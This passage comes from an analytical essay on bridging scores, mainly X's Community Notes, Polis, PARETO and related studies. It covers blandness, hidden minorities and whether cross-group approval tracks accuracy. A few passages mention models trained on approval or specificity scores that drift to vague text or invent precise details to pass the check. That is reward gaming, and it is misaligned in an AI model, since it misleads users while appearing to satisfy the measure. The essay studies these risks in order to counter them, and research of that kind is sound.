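To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings that X had requested from randomly chosen contributors. Of these ratings, 85.8% were favorable for the notes only the rule published and 86.5% for the notes only X published, a difference within the margin of error. For all the notes X published, the share was 90.8%. Lowering X's threshold or intercept penalty to add a similar number of notes added worse ones. A looser version of X's newer Gaussian scorer did slightly better than the rule, by 2.1 percentage points on the notes that only one of them added.

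The results suggest that X could publish many more notes without much loss of quality. They provide less evidence about bridging, because the quality measure pools all the ratings and is therefore a utilitarian score over persons. The score could stay high even if one side disliked many of the added notes. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to seeing those notes in public.

The table compares the main scores with the three standard welfare functions.

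| Score or system | Closest welfare function | Whose approval it combines | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes intercept | Average | Two sides of one viewpoint scale | The side nearer zero counts more, and some weights can be negative |
| X's decision to display a note | Average with minimums | The same two sides | Requires a high average and some support from each side |
| Supernotes | Average | A simulated jury on the same scale | No penalties |
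| Laprevotte's rule | None of the three | Two sides, compared separately | Inherits trade-offs from X's past decisions |
| Polis | Product | Opinion groups found from votes | Ignores group sizes |
| Remesh | Minimum | Groups named in advance | Sensitive to errors in small groups |
| p-means | Average to minimum, depending on p | Two sides of each division | Someone has to choose p |
| Pairwise disagreement, from Blair and colleagues | Product | Two sides of every division | Multiplies shares of the whole population |
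| Maximum equal approval | Minimum | Two sides of an issue | Exact only if answers can vary continuously |
| DeepMind's 2022 system | Average in the main version | Individual members | Also tested with the other two |
| Habermas Machine | None of the three | Individual members' rankings | A majority can outvote a compromise |
| Blair and Larson's lottery | Product | Individual participants | Applies to expected scores |
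| Blair and Larson's search | Minimum | Individual participants | Uses simulated participants |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Minimum | Groups of annotators | Uses predicted rewards |
| Standard reward model | Average | Individual annotators | Averages how often people prefer an answer to the alternatives |

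## Whether rewarding cross-group approval produces bland answers

Whichever welfare function a developer picks, a model can raise its bridging score either by finding claims that people on both sides value or by dropping claims that some of them dislike. Critics expect models to mostly drop claims, because that is easier than finding common ground, and so to produce bland answers.

Training makes this worry more serious. A person writing a fact-checking note may keep a sentence that will annoy some readers because she thinks they should know what it says, but a model trained only on approval gets no reward for informing them. If vague wording earns even slightly more approval on average, each round of training will push the model further toward it. Li and colleagues, who proposed training models on Community Notes ratings, warned that a model rewarded only for its predicted score would quickly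 find a "safe, bland optimum".

Groups of experts can also produce bland answers without AI. In the Delphi method, organizers survey a panel several times, showing members the group's answers between rounds, until most members agree. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that the answers can drift toward generalized statements and lose the conditions and caveats that make expert advice useful. For example, a panel might start by discussing which patients should take a drug and at what dose, but end up recommending it for "suitable patients" without specifying either.

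"Bland" can mean three problems. An answer can be vague about the user's question, a system can avoid contested topics, and many outputs can read alike even if each one is informative. A score can cause any of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

### When a vague answer scores best

Suppose a text makes k separate claims, and each reader, on either side, has a chance r of rejecting any given claim. If people approve of a text only when they accept everything in it, its approval rate is

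(1 − r)^k.

Every extra claim lowers this rate, so a text with no claims does best. Now suppose people also need to find at least one claim useful, and that each claim has a chance u of being useful to a given reader. The approval rate becomes

(1 − r)^k − (1 − r − u)^k.

An empty text now gets no approval. The table sets u at 50%.

| Number of claims | Readers must accept every claim (r = 10%) | Readers must also find one useful (r = 10%) | Readers must also find one useful (r = 30%) |
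|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Both sides approve at the same rate in this example, so the same text scores highest under the average, the product and the minimum. Which text that is depends on the subject and on whether readers judge a text by its usefulness or only by whether they accept it. When readers reject 10% of claims, the most popular useful text makes three claims, but when they reject 30%, it makes only one. The incentive to say little is therefore strongest on the most divisive subjects.

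The choice of score matters when the two sides approve of an answer to different degrees. In the earlier comparison of three answers, the bland answer had approval of 0.55 from both sides and the substantive one had 0.85 and 0.50, so the bland answer ranked first only under scores close to the minimum. But this ranking depends on how much approval an answer can get by saying little. If the bland answer's approval rose to about 0.65 on both sides, it would also rank first under the product, and at about 0.68 it would rank first under the plain average. A developer then couldn't avoid vague answers by switching from maximin to either of those scores.

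Vague answers also win more easily when every substantive answer does badly with one side. If the best substantive answer had approval of 0.85 from one group and 0.30 from the other, the bland answer, with 0.55 from each, would score higher on the product but lower on the average.

### How the raters' question changes the result

Polis, Remesh and DeepMind's 2022 system ask people how much they agree with a statement. Community Notes asks whether a note is helpful, and under Stray's original definition of neutrality, the test is whether an answer fairly includes a person's view. If a chatbot responded to a question about police funding by saying that every community deserves to be safe, almost everyone would agree, but few people would find the answer helpful, and neither side would find its own view in it. The answer could score near the top on agreement and near the bottom on helpfulness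 and fair inclusion.

The risk is therefore highest for systems that ask people whether they agree with a statement. Konya and colleagues, who used such a system with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, say that ranking by agreement alone may have a "natural bias towards anodyne statements". People who disagree can more easily endorse an abstract statement than a specific one, but the abstract one may be useless as the basis for a peace agreement. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of an abstract statement.

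The peacebuilding project's results are less discouraging. At the end, participants voted on five joint demands to world leaders and ranked them. The ranking gave equal weight to Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

| Demand | Lowest agreement on any side | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 |
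| Create an international fund for a long-term solution | 93% | 3 |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |

The ceasefire demand is specific, so seeking agreement on every side didn't prevent the group from asking for something concrete. But a maximin score would have ranked it fourth, behind a demand to include civil society, which these participants belonged to. Differences of one or two percentage points among about 120 people mean little. The larger problem is that nearly everyone agreed with all five demands, so the agreement rates couldn't show which one people cared about most.

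The gap is wider among the group's messages to residents of the region. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest agreement of the five, at 84%, yet came second in the ranking. Asking people to rank statements as well as approve them is an easy way to keep harmless statements from crowding out important ones. However, the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, and a more hostile group might not have agreed on any of the specific demands.

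Asking raters a different question may help less than the police example suggests, because ratings for approval, fairness and inclusion rose and fell together in the PARETO study by Stray and colleagues. People who like an answer may rate everything about it highly. One of the study's seven statements covered how well the answer summarized the issue, but none covered whether readers had learned anything.

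### What the favorable evidence measures

PARETO is evidence that one unwelcome claim isn't enough to lose a reader. People approved of the balanced answers even though half of each one argued for the other side. Participants gave high ratings (an average of at least 0.75 over the seven statements) to 42% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 37% of the models' default answers and 34% of one-sided answers.

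An approval test also detects bland answers, such as refusals, that a test for political slant would miss. Stray and colleagues note that a refusal can have no slant and still not win as much approval as possible. Participants were more likely to praise one-sided answers than default ones for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing. One participant liked Grok's answer on gun control because it stated a position directly.

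But PARETO doesn't test the critics' main claim. None of the eight answers to each question was deliberately vague, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether a vague answer would have beaten the balanced one. All the answers were about the same length, and the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. The balanced answer's high approval shows that an informative text can be popular, but it doesn't show that training on approval would produce one.

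Li and Bakker's test of AI-written notes on X gives more direct evidence about content. The AI notes averaged 35.8 words, compared with 26.9 for human notes, and had more links. They were also harder to read and more negative in tone, which one wouldn't expect of text that avoids giving offense. Raters' tags allow a closer comparison on posts that had both kinds of note.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
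|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Important context | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The first three tags come from people who rated a note at least somewhat helpful, and the others from people who rated it somewhat helpful or worse.

The advantage in unbiased language concerns tone, and a note can make a firm correction in neutral language. Good sources are a closer measure of how informative a note is, but a well-sourced note can still avoid the main point. The AI and human notes didn't differ significantly on the tags for context and missing points, which come closest to measuring blandness. The two sets of notes seem to have been about equally informative. But Li and Bakker didn't train their model on ratings, so the comparison doesn't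 show what such training would do.

The best evidence on consensus statements comes from the Habermas Machine. Outside raters found its statements more informative than the shorter ones written by amateur mediators. The system chose the best of 16 drafts, which favors statements that people approve of, but much less strongly than rewarding a model for approval over many rounds of training. No one appears to have published a study that trains a model on a bridging score and then measures how specific its answers become.

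### Requiring an answer to say something

Konya and colleagues call for an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is, which a developer could combine with a bridging score. The developer could set a minimum for concreteness and choose the text with the highest bridging score among those that meet it. In the comparison of three answers, the substantive answer would win even under the maximin score if the minimum excluded the bland one. Adding the two measures would be riskier, because enough extra approval could offset a vague answer's lack of content.

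Length is the easiest property of an answer to measure, but it is a poor guide to content. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), which describes a system for summarizing a population's opinions, sets minimum lengths of 8 and 10 words for statements on two datasets. The 11-word sentence "The wage should be fair to workers and to employers alike" would meet both minimums without specifying what the wage should be.

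*Agora* uses a more demanding test, in which a language model scores each statement from 0 to 100 for clarity, coherence, use of evidence, specificity and acknowledgment of uncertainty. The score doesn't depend on how many people support the statement, so a detailed proposal with a clear position can do well despite low support, and broad support doesn't raise the score of a vague statement.

Automatic measures of quality can fail without anyone noticing. In the six-month trial of social media feeds, Stray and colleagues had planned to promote nuanced posts but dropped their nuance classifier because it mostly detected comment length. A model trained to pass a test for specificity might also add precise but irrelevant details, or invent them. When the evidence on a question is thin, an honest answer may have to be short and general. It is therefore safer to require a minimum level of information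 when choosing among drafts that someone has already checked for accuracy than to reward it directly in training.

### Controversial topics pushed down

A ranking system can make a feed bland by showing people less about the subjects that divide them, even if it promotes no vague posts. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), using data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple bridging score could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics.

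Both effects make sense if the score compares content across all topics. People on opposing sides may both like a well-reported article about abortion, but probably not as much as they both like a recipe. Ranking a link far enough down a feed has about the same effect as removing it, although "censors" is a strong word for a lower ranking. The finding is awkward for supporters of bridging, which was meant to improve the way people argue. *Birdwatch*, for example, quotes a definition in which bridging-based ranking rewards positive interactions "even when the topic may be divisive".

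Milli and colleagues suggest taking topic into account when a system ranks items across many topics. One way would be to subtract each topic's average score from the scores of its items. Suppose two articles on abortion have bridging scores of 0.30 and 0.45, and two on gardening have 0.70 and 0.74. Ranking by raw score puts both gardening articles first. After the subtraction, the higher-scoring abortion article comes first, because it is 0.075 above its topic's average, while the higher-scoring gardening article is only 0.02 above.

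Comparing articles only with others on the same topic would keep contested topics visible, but an article could rank highly just because the others were worse. Someone also has to define the topics. If "abortion" is one topic, the system can still favor a story about a clinic's new building over one about the law. Narrower topics would prevent that but leave fewer articles to compare. Milli and colleagues recommend the change only if the goal is to preserve the feed's existing mix of subjects, which not everyone wants.

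A chatbot has less opportunity to avoid topics, because the user chooses the question. Developers usually train it by comparing answers to the same prompt, so it gains no advantage from easier prompts. It can still answer an easier question than the one asked, for instance by listing each state's abortion laws when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. X's AI note writers have more freedom because they choose which posts to work on, and their quotas already discourage them from choosing difficult posts.

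### A feed chosen to interest both parties

The Diverse Approval feed in the social media trial had a rough safeguard against topic avoidance. The posts it swapped in were also about political or social issues, and it usually kept such posts at 15% of the feed or more. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The system required a rating of at least 3 for both and favored posts with a higher minimum rating, which is a maximin rule. Because the ratings covered interest, a dull post should have scored poorly, but the team didn't systematically check the model's ratings against people's.

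Stray and colleagues measured how people used the three platforms on their computers. Those with the Diverse Approval feed spent about half a minute less per day on X, where the average was three minutes. They also liked, shared or otherwise engaged with posts on X about 0.5 fewer times per day, where the average was two. Time on Facebook and Reddit didn't change significantly, and engagement on Reddit rose slightly.

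The drop in time spent on X could mean that posts acceptable to both parties are duller. Replacing posts doesn't by itself explain the drop, because the trial's Challenging Stereotypes feed also replaced political posts with ones from outside the user's feed, and time on X rose by about 0.36 minutes. But people also spend time on posts that make them angry, so less time doesn't necessarily mean less value. The result may also depend on which posts were available. The Diverse Approval feed drew partly on governors, members of Congress and civil society groups, whose posts can be dull.

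Participants' answers to a survey gave little evidence that Diverse Approval made their feeds worse. The researchers asked whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. An index of the four answers fell by a statistically insignificant 0.01 standard deviations with Diverse Approval, compared with 0.064 with Challenging Stereotypes and 0.068 with the feed that added news. But the index combines good and bad experiences, so it could have stayed almost the same if people learned less and also saw fewer unpleasant posts.

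### One inoffensive style

Even if every answer is specific and no topic is missing, the answers can all sound the same. Li and colleagues warned that AI notes could converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style because it passes X's scoring formula. They feared that this would make the information people see sterile and devalue more expressive or nuanced notes written by people. Human writers who used AI to draft or polish their notes could drift toward the same style. The warning matters more now that X's own AI accounts write so many of the notes it displays.

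Sameness is harder to detect than vagueness because it only shows when notes are compared. Models can also produce it without being trained on a bridging score. Stray and colleagues had GPT write extra versions of its answers for PARETO partly because language models' default answers are known to cover too little of the range of possible responses. A fair test would therefore have to compare a model trained on a bridging score with a similar model trained some other way. X could make a similar comparison using the paired notes from its standard and specially trained models.

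Li and Bakker's data include one rough indicator of blandness, which is how much the notes rely on the same sources. The ten websites cited most in AI notes appeared about 45 times per 100 notes, compared with about 41 for the ten cited most in human notes. Since each AI note had more links, the AI notes' sources don't seem to have been any less varied. This comparison doesn't cover style or argument, and Li and Bakker list AI's effect on the diversity of fact-checking among the questions that still need study.

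Some sameness is harmless or even useful. Readers may prefer notes in a plain, predictable style, and the case for a neutral chatbot depends on people with different politics getting similar information. Sameness does more harm by keeping raters from seeing alternatives. If every draft follows a formula that worked last year, nobody will discover a better way to explain a correction to people who distrust it.

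Li and colleagues would therefore reward a model for novelty as well as for its predicted score. A note could earn this reward through an unusual style, a different framing or a new line of research, and the model could learn from human-written examples. The reward would have to be large enough to change what the model writes, but not so large that it produces odd notes that few people like. Unusual wording is easier to produce than an original argument, so rewarding stylistic novelty could lead the model to repeat the same bland message in different styles. Rewarding new evidence or a new framing would be more useful, but that kind of novelty is harder to measure.

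Trying something new is safer in Community Notes than in a chatbot. Volunteers rate each note before most users see it, so a failed attempt takes some of their time but rarely reaches the public. A chatbot's attempts go straight to the person who asked.

### Several answers instead of one

A developer could also stop looking for a single text that everyone accepts. The system in *Generative Social Choice* identifies groups of people and writes a separate statement for each. It prompts the model to give a single, clear and very detailed position, and not to list several viewpoints. Because each statement is for one group, it doesn't need to leave out what another group would dislike.

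This is the most direct remedy for vagueness, but it gives up much of the purpose of bridging. A set of statements on abortion could consist of two well-written statements, each expressing a position one side already held. The set would describe the disagreement accurately without identifying anything the sides share, and people might read only the statement they agree with.

PARETO's balanced answers, which put opposing arguments in one text, are a compromise between the two approaches. A developer could go further by having each side choose the strongest version of its own case, then asking both sides to approve the combined answer. That answer would be more likely to keep specific arguments, because the people who hold each view would choose how to present it.

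Length limits how many positions an answer can cover. PARETO's answers had about 150 words for two sides, and many issues have more than two. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. If an answer of the same length had to cover five or six positions, each would get a sentence or so, and the answer could become vague again.

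## Which disagreements the score can see

A bridging score protects only the groups whose approval it measures separately, and it counts everyone else as part of a larger group. An answer can therefore be specific and popular on both sides, yet unacceptable to a smaller group within them.

Suppose a city has 2,000 residents, half on the left and half on the right, and one of them proposes turning all the parking spaces on the main street into café terraces. On each side, 100 of the 1,000 people have a disability that keeps them from walking far, and they would lose the only parking near the shops. The proposal has approval from 85% of other residents but only 15% of disabled residents. Its approval rate on each side is therefore

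0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78.

A second proposal would add terraces but keep the disabled parking, and 75% of every group approves of it.

| Score | Terraces everywhere | Keep disabled parking |
|---|---|---|
| Average of left and right | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Product of left and right | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Minimum of left and right | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Average, with disabled residents as a third group | 0.57 | 0.75 |
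| Product, with disabled residents as a third group | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Minimum, with disabled residents as a third group | 0.15 | 0.75 |

All three scores rank the first proposal higher when left and right are the only groups, but the second when disabled residents count as a group. Even if all 200 disabled residents rejected the first proposal, its approval on each side would fall only to 0.765, and it would still win. The maximin score is meant to protect whoever is worst off, but here it protects disabled residents no more than the average does.

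### Four ways of finding the sides

On Remesh, the organizers choose the groups in advance, so the score would reflect the objection if they had thought to ask about disability. They need to know the dispute well enough to guess who might object. Listing every group they can think of wouldn't work well, because with many small groups, the lowest approval rate is often low by chance.

Polis finds its groups from the votes, so it can reveal one that nobody expected. But its map keeps only the two directions along which votes differ most, and a small minority has little effect on those directions. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, a comment that splits people evenly has a variance of 1, while one that splits them 10% to 90% has a variance of 0.36. If disabled residents vote like their neighbors on everything except parking, Polis will probably put them in their neighbors' groups.

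Community Notes places everyone on one learned viewpoint axis. The disabled residents in the example are spread evenly along it, so their objections don't make the proposal look one-sided. A note with the same approval rates would have a viewpoint factor of about zero and would pass X's threshold with a few hundred ratings from typical raters.

PARETO, the study of balanced chatbot answers, sorts people by their position on each issue. In the example, 170 of the 440 residents who oppose the terraces are disabled, so disabled people make up 39% of the opposing side instead of 10% of each political side. An answer that ignored them would have more trouble winning the opponents' approval. But sorting people by position misses differences in their reasons, so an answer could still win over the other 270 opponents by discussing noise and lost trade without mentioning access.

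### The second axis in *Two Fault Lines*

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough for Community Notes. They refitted X's basic model with two viewpoint factors, instead of one, for each rater and each note. They used data that X released in June 2026, fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes.

They interpret the first axis as left versus right. On the second, notes about COVID and Ukraine are the furthest from the center, while notes about immigration are close to it. They interpret this axis as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives might agree about immigration but disagree about whether to believe a health agency. If both find a vaccine note helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement, but a model with one political axis puts both people on the same side.

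A model with more factors can fit its own data better just by chance, so the researchers checked how well each version predicted ratings they had held back. For this comparison they used a later, smaller release of 55.7 million ratings.

| Viewpoint factors | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second factor reduced the error by 6%, a larger relative gain than X's team found in 2022. A third factor barely reduced it further. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, adding a second factor did not reduce the error. They also estimated raters' positions without using notes about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate those notes. For both topics, the second factor improved the predictions more than the first did.

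This is strong evidence that a second pattern of disagreement exists, but weaker evidence that it reflects trust in institutions. The researchers had no direct measure of trust. The second factor that predicted the COVID and Ukraine ratings was only weakly related to the second factor in the main analysis. Part of the second axis may also reflect region or language, since X's regional and language groupings explain about 7% of its variation among active raters.

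X seldom publishes notes that divide people along the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and were in the fifth that divided raters least by politics. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the center of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

The paper doesn't estimate how many notes would change status if X counted the second axis. Under X's current rule, adding the axis wouldn't get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in the two-axis model too. The effect would depend on whether a new rule required agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the current system, or accepted agreement across either one, which would be looser. X now publishes only 0.45% of notes that divide left from right but not people who trust institutions from people who don't. Under the looser rule, it could publish more of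 them.

When an unmeasured divide splits raters into two large groups, strong disapproval from one of them lowers the average enough to keep the note hidden, even though the model scores the note as less helpful rather than divisive. A group as small as the disabled residents can't lower the average that much, so unmeasured divides are most dangerous for small minorities.

According to documentation quoted by Andreou and Sirivianos, X uses one factor in its model "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. Extra factors carry another risk, because they can reflect anything that makes people rate notes differently, including tone or humor. In the interview with Baxter and colleagues, Keith Coleman says that people disagree about whether jokes and satire need notes. If a factor captured that difference, requiring agreement between people who differ on it could block a useful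 correction over a matter of taste. The COVID and Ukraine test can't rule this out, since a person's taste in notes probably carries over from one topic to another.

### Averaging over many divides

Blair and colleagues propose averaging over the divisions made by every comment, which avoids choosing one set of sides. A minority's objections can then affect the score without anyone naming the group, as long as some comments separate its members from everyone else.

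How much disability divisions affect the score depends on how many comments divide residents by disability. Suppose all the other comments in the city's consultation divide residents either by politics or by disability. With the minimum, the plan for terraces everywhere scores 0.78 on each political division and 0.15 on each disability division, while the plan that keeps disabled parking scores 0.75 on both. The second plan scores higher overall once about 5% of the comments, or three in 50, divide residents by disability. With pairwise disagreement, the researchers' product-like score, the threshold is about 23%, or 12 in 50, because that score gives less weight to divisions in which one side is small.

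The main drawback of averaging is that a deep division counts no more than a trivial one. In a city recovering from ethnic violence, a comment about who should control the police and a comment about the color of café umbrellas would have equal weight if each divided people in half. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their method collapses ideological distance, the importance of an issue and strategic voting into a single measure of disagreement.

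The researchers expect contentious issues to attract more comments. If they do, large or vocal groups will get more weight than a small minority, which may write only one or two comments. Moderators or language models could correct the imbalance by reweighting the comments, but someone would again have to decide which disagreements matter, as Remesh's organizers do.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

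A score can also miss a disagreement if people stop expressing it. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when someone's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum Rating Impact before they can write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards people for anticipating the majority's verdict instead of giving their own.

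Between the periods before and after October 1, 2022, the share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and their average position moved toward the center. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

These changes fit the argument, but Twitter also launched notes across the United States that October, which brought in new raters and a much larger audience. The researchers partly address this by following 1,202 people active both before and after. The correlation between this group's ratings and the ratings their viewpoints would predict fell from 0.79 to 0.53. New arrivals can't explain that drop, although the launch could still have changed how existing members behaved.

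Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, whether or not they agree with the majority. The method first fits the usual model and calculates each rater's average squared error,

σ_u² = average of (actual rating − predicted rating)².

It then refits the model, weighting each of that person's ratings by 1/σ_u². Someone whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2 gets four times the weight of someone whose ratings differ by 0.4. A conservative who consistently disagrees with a liberal majority keeps her influence, because the model predicts her disagreement.

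The researchers tested this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting one week ahead. The weighted model's mean error was 5.7% lower than the standard model's, and its median error was 28.0% lower, so it improved typical predictions much more than it reduced the largest errors. Because the test used past ratings, it can't show whether people would rate more honestly under the new rule, and it also doesn't show whether the rule would select better notes.

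Weighting raters by predictability could make the hidden-minority problem worse. Suppose a disabled rater's ratings differ from the model's predictions by 0.2 on most notes but by 0.8 on the 10% that concern access. Her average squared error is 0.10 instead of 0.04, so all her ratings get only 40% of the weight they would otherwise have. She may be entirely consistent, but the model has no axis for her view. Someone who always rates along party lines, however, would look very reliable. Adding the missing axis first would reduce this problem.

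### Volunteers are not the public

Even a model with the right axes can measure disagreement only among the people who rate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that Community Notes contributors choose to take part and that X publishes nothing about their demographics or politics. Researchers therefore can't adjust the ratings to match the population the way pollsters do.

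Most of the ratings also come from a small group. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings, and the top 1% supplied 23.1%. The model learns its axis from those ratings, so the most active raters have the most influence over which disagreements it represents. The notes reflect their writers' views, with 71.2% falling on the writer's own side of the main axis.

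Agreement among volunteers may not carry over to the public. In the 2022 survey experiment, far fewer Republicans than Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, so the right-leaning volunteers who approved them were apparently not typical Republicans. Supernotes, which uses simulated juries to choose AI-written notes, draws its jurors from the same volunteers, so a larger jury wouldn't be more representative. A paid survey such as PARETO lets researchers control who takes part, but PARETO covered only Americans.

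### Other countries and languages

X's team developed the model in the United States, where a single left-right axis describes much of politics, but describing politics in other countries may take more than one axis. *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (2023) found at least four dimensions of attitude that separate political groups in France.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked how well X's single axis fits 13 countries. They estimated each X account's politics from the members of parliament it followed, then used those estimates to predict which side of the axis the notes on its posts would fall on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. The axis was close to each country's main political divide, though in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes toward elites.

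This is reassuring because it suggests the model doesn't sort people in other countries by American politics. People mostly rate notes in their own language, so the axis can represent different disputes in different places. But a good match with the main divide is only weak evidence about how well the axis represents minorities whose members fall on both sides of that divide.

A score that detects a country's main divide also makes notes about that divide harder to publish. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes from the same weeks.

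| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which both sides want to stop.

The more basic problem in smaller languages is a shortage of raters. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) studied 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 and found strong participation in some languages and very little in others. X uses separate models for newer regions and non-English communities to make it easier for notes there to qualify.

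Those models don't seem to help everyone. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. X published 149 of them, none because of a group model. That is 7.8%, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the usual number. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, about the same as the overall rate. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment, at 9.3%. The adjustment is imperfect, because publication itself brings in more ratings, but it suggests that small languages mainly lack raters.

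Andreou and Sirivianos advise against lowering the threshold for small languages, where a coordinated group could most easily get its own notes published. They recommend recruiting more raters and suggest that machine translation could let people rate notes in languages they don't read. But raters from elsewhere may not be divided over the same issues as the note's readers.

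## Whether cross-group approval is a sign of accuracy

Bridging scores measure approval, and people sometimes approve of things that are false. Still, approval from opposing sides should be better evidence of accuracy than approval from one side, because the two groups of raters have different biases. Raters on either side may let through a false claim that flatters their own side, but they have no such motive to accept one that flatters the other.

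This argument is related to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that such assumptions rarely hold in politics, where people differ in both ability and motivation.

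### When both sides make the same mistake

Suppose volunteers propose 100 accurate notes and 100 inaccurate ones. Each side approves 80% of the accurate notes and 30% of the inaccurate ones, and the two sides' mistakes are unrelated. Both sides then approve 64 accurate notes (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 inaccurate ones (0.3 × 0.3), so 88% of the notes they both approve are accurate. Of the notes that a particular side approves, 73% are accurate.

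In general, if a side approves accurate notes at rate a and inaccurate ones at rate b, its approval multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by a/b:

odds after both approve = odds before × (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂).

In the example, the odds rise from even to about 7 to 1. Opposing biases can raise them further. If every inaccurate note favors one side, which approves it 50% of the time, and annoys the other, which approves it 10% of the time, both sides approve only 5 inaccurate notes.

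Now suppose the notes concern a misconception that both sides share. Each side approves 80% of the notes that repeat it and 30% of the notes that correct it. A note that both sides approve then has only a 12% chance of being accurate.

| Situation | Accurate notes approved (of 100) | Inaccurate notes approved (of 100) | Share of approved notes that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side's approval is enough | 80 | 30 | 73% |
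| Both must approve, unrelated mistakes | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both must approve, opposing biases | 64 | 5 | 93% |
| Both must approve, shared misconception | 9 | 64 | 12% |
| Both must approve, unrelated mistakes except for a shared misconception in one note in ten | 58.5 | 14.5 | 80% |

Adding more raters can't correct a misconception they share. In the last row, a majority vote among a very large number of such raters would still be wrong about one note in ten, so accuracy could never exceed 90%.

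The argument also requires each side to approve accurate notes more often than inaccurate ones. If one side approves both equally often, a/b is 1 and its approval adds no evidence. A bridging score would still require that approval, so it would reject some accurate notes without making the approved ones more reliable.

Finally, people have to rate sincerely. Selvam and colleagues, who worked with X's team, found that a few coordinated ratings could raise some notes above the threshold, and X has deployed a countermeasure. Milder insincerity also matters, because raters who try to guess the verdict instead of giving their own view will tend to make the same mistakes.

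### What accuracy checks have found

Research supports the assumption that panels of ordinary people are competent at judging accuracy. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), Martel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that small, diverse groups are roughly as precise as professional fact-checkers at identifying misinformation. Goyal and colleagues cite similar results for politically balanced groups.

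Members of these panels judge whether content is accurate, while volunteers on X's Community Notes choose what to rate and judge whether a note is helpful. Researchers also usually pool a panel's judgments, so the results don't establish that requiring approval from both sides improves on averaging the judgments of a balanced group.

The best-known check of the notes' accuracy is a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that John Ayers and colleagues collected 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 657 concerned COVID-19 vaccines. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205. They found 97.5%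 of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. The reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before resolving their differences.

For a sample of this size, the true share is probably between 94% and 99%. The result is impressive, but the notes covered one subject on which medical authorities had already published a great deal, and one of the researchers said that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". The published accounts don't compare these notes with ones that raters rejected. If most proposed vaccine notes were accurate anyway, the bridging formula contributed little to the result. All the notes were also written before X allowed AI writers.

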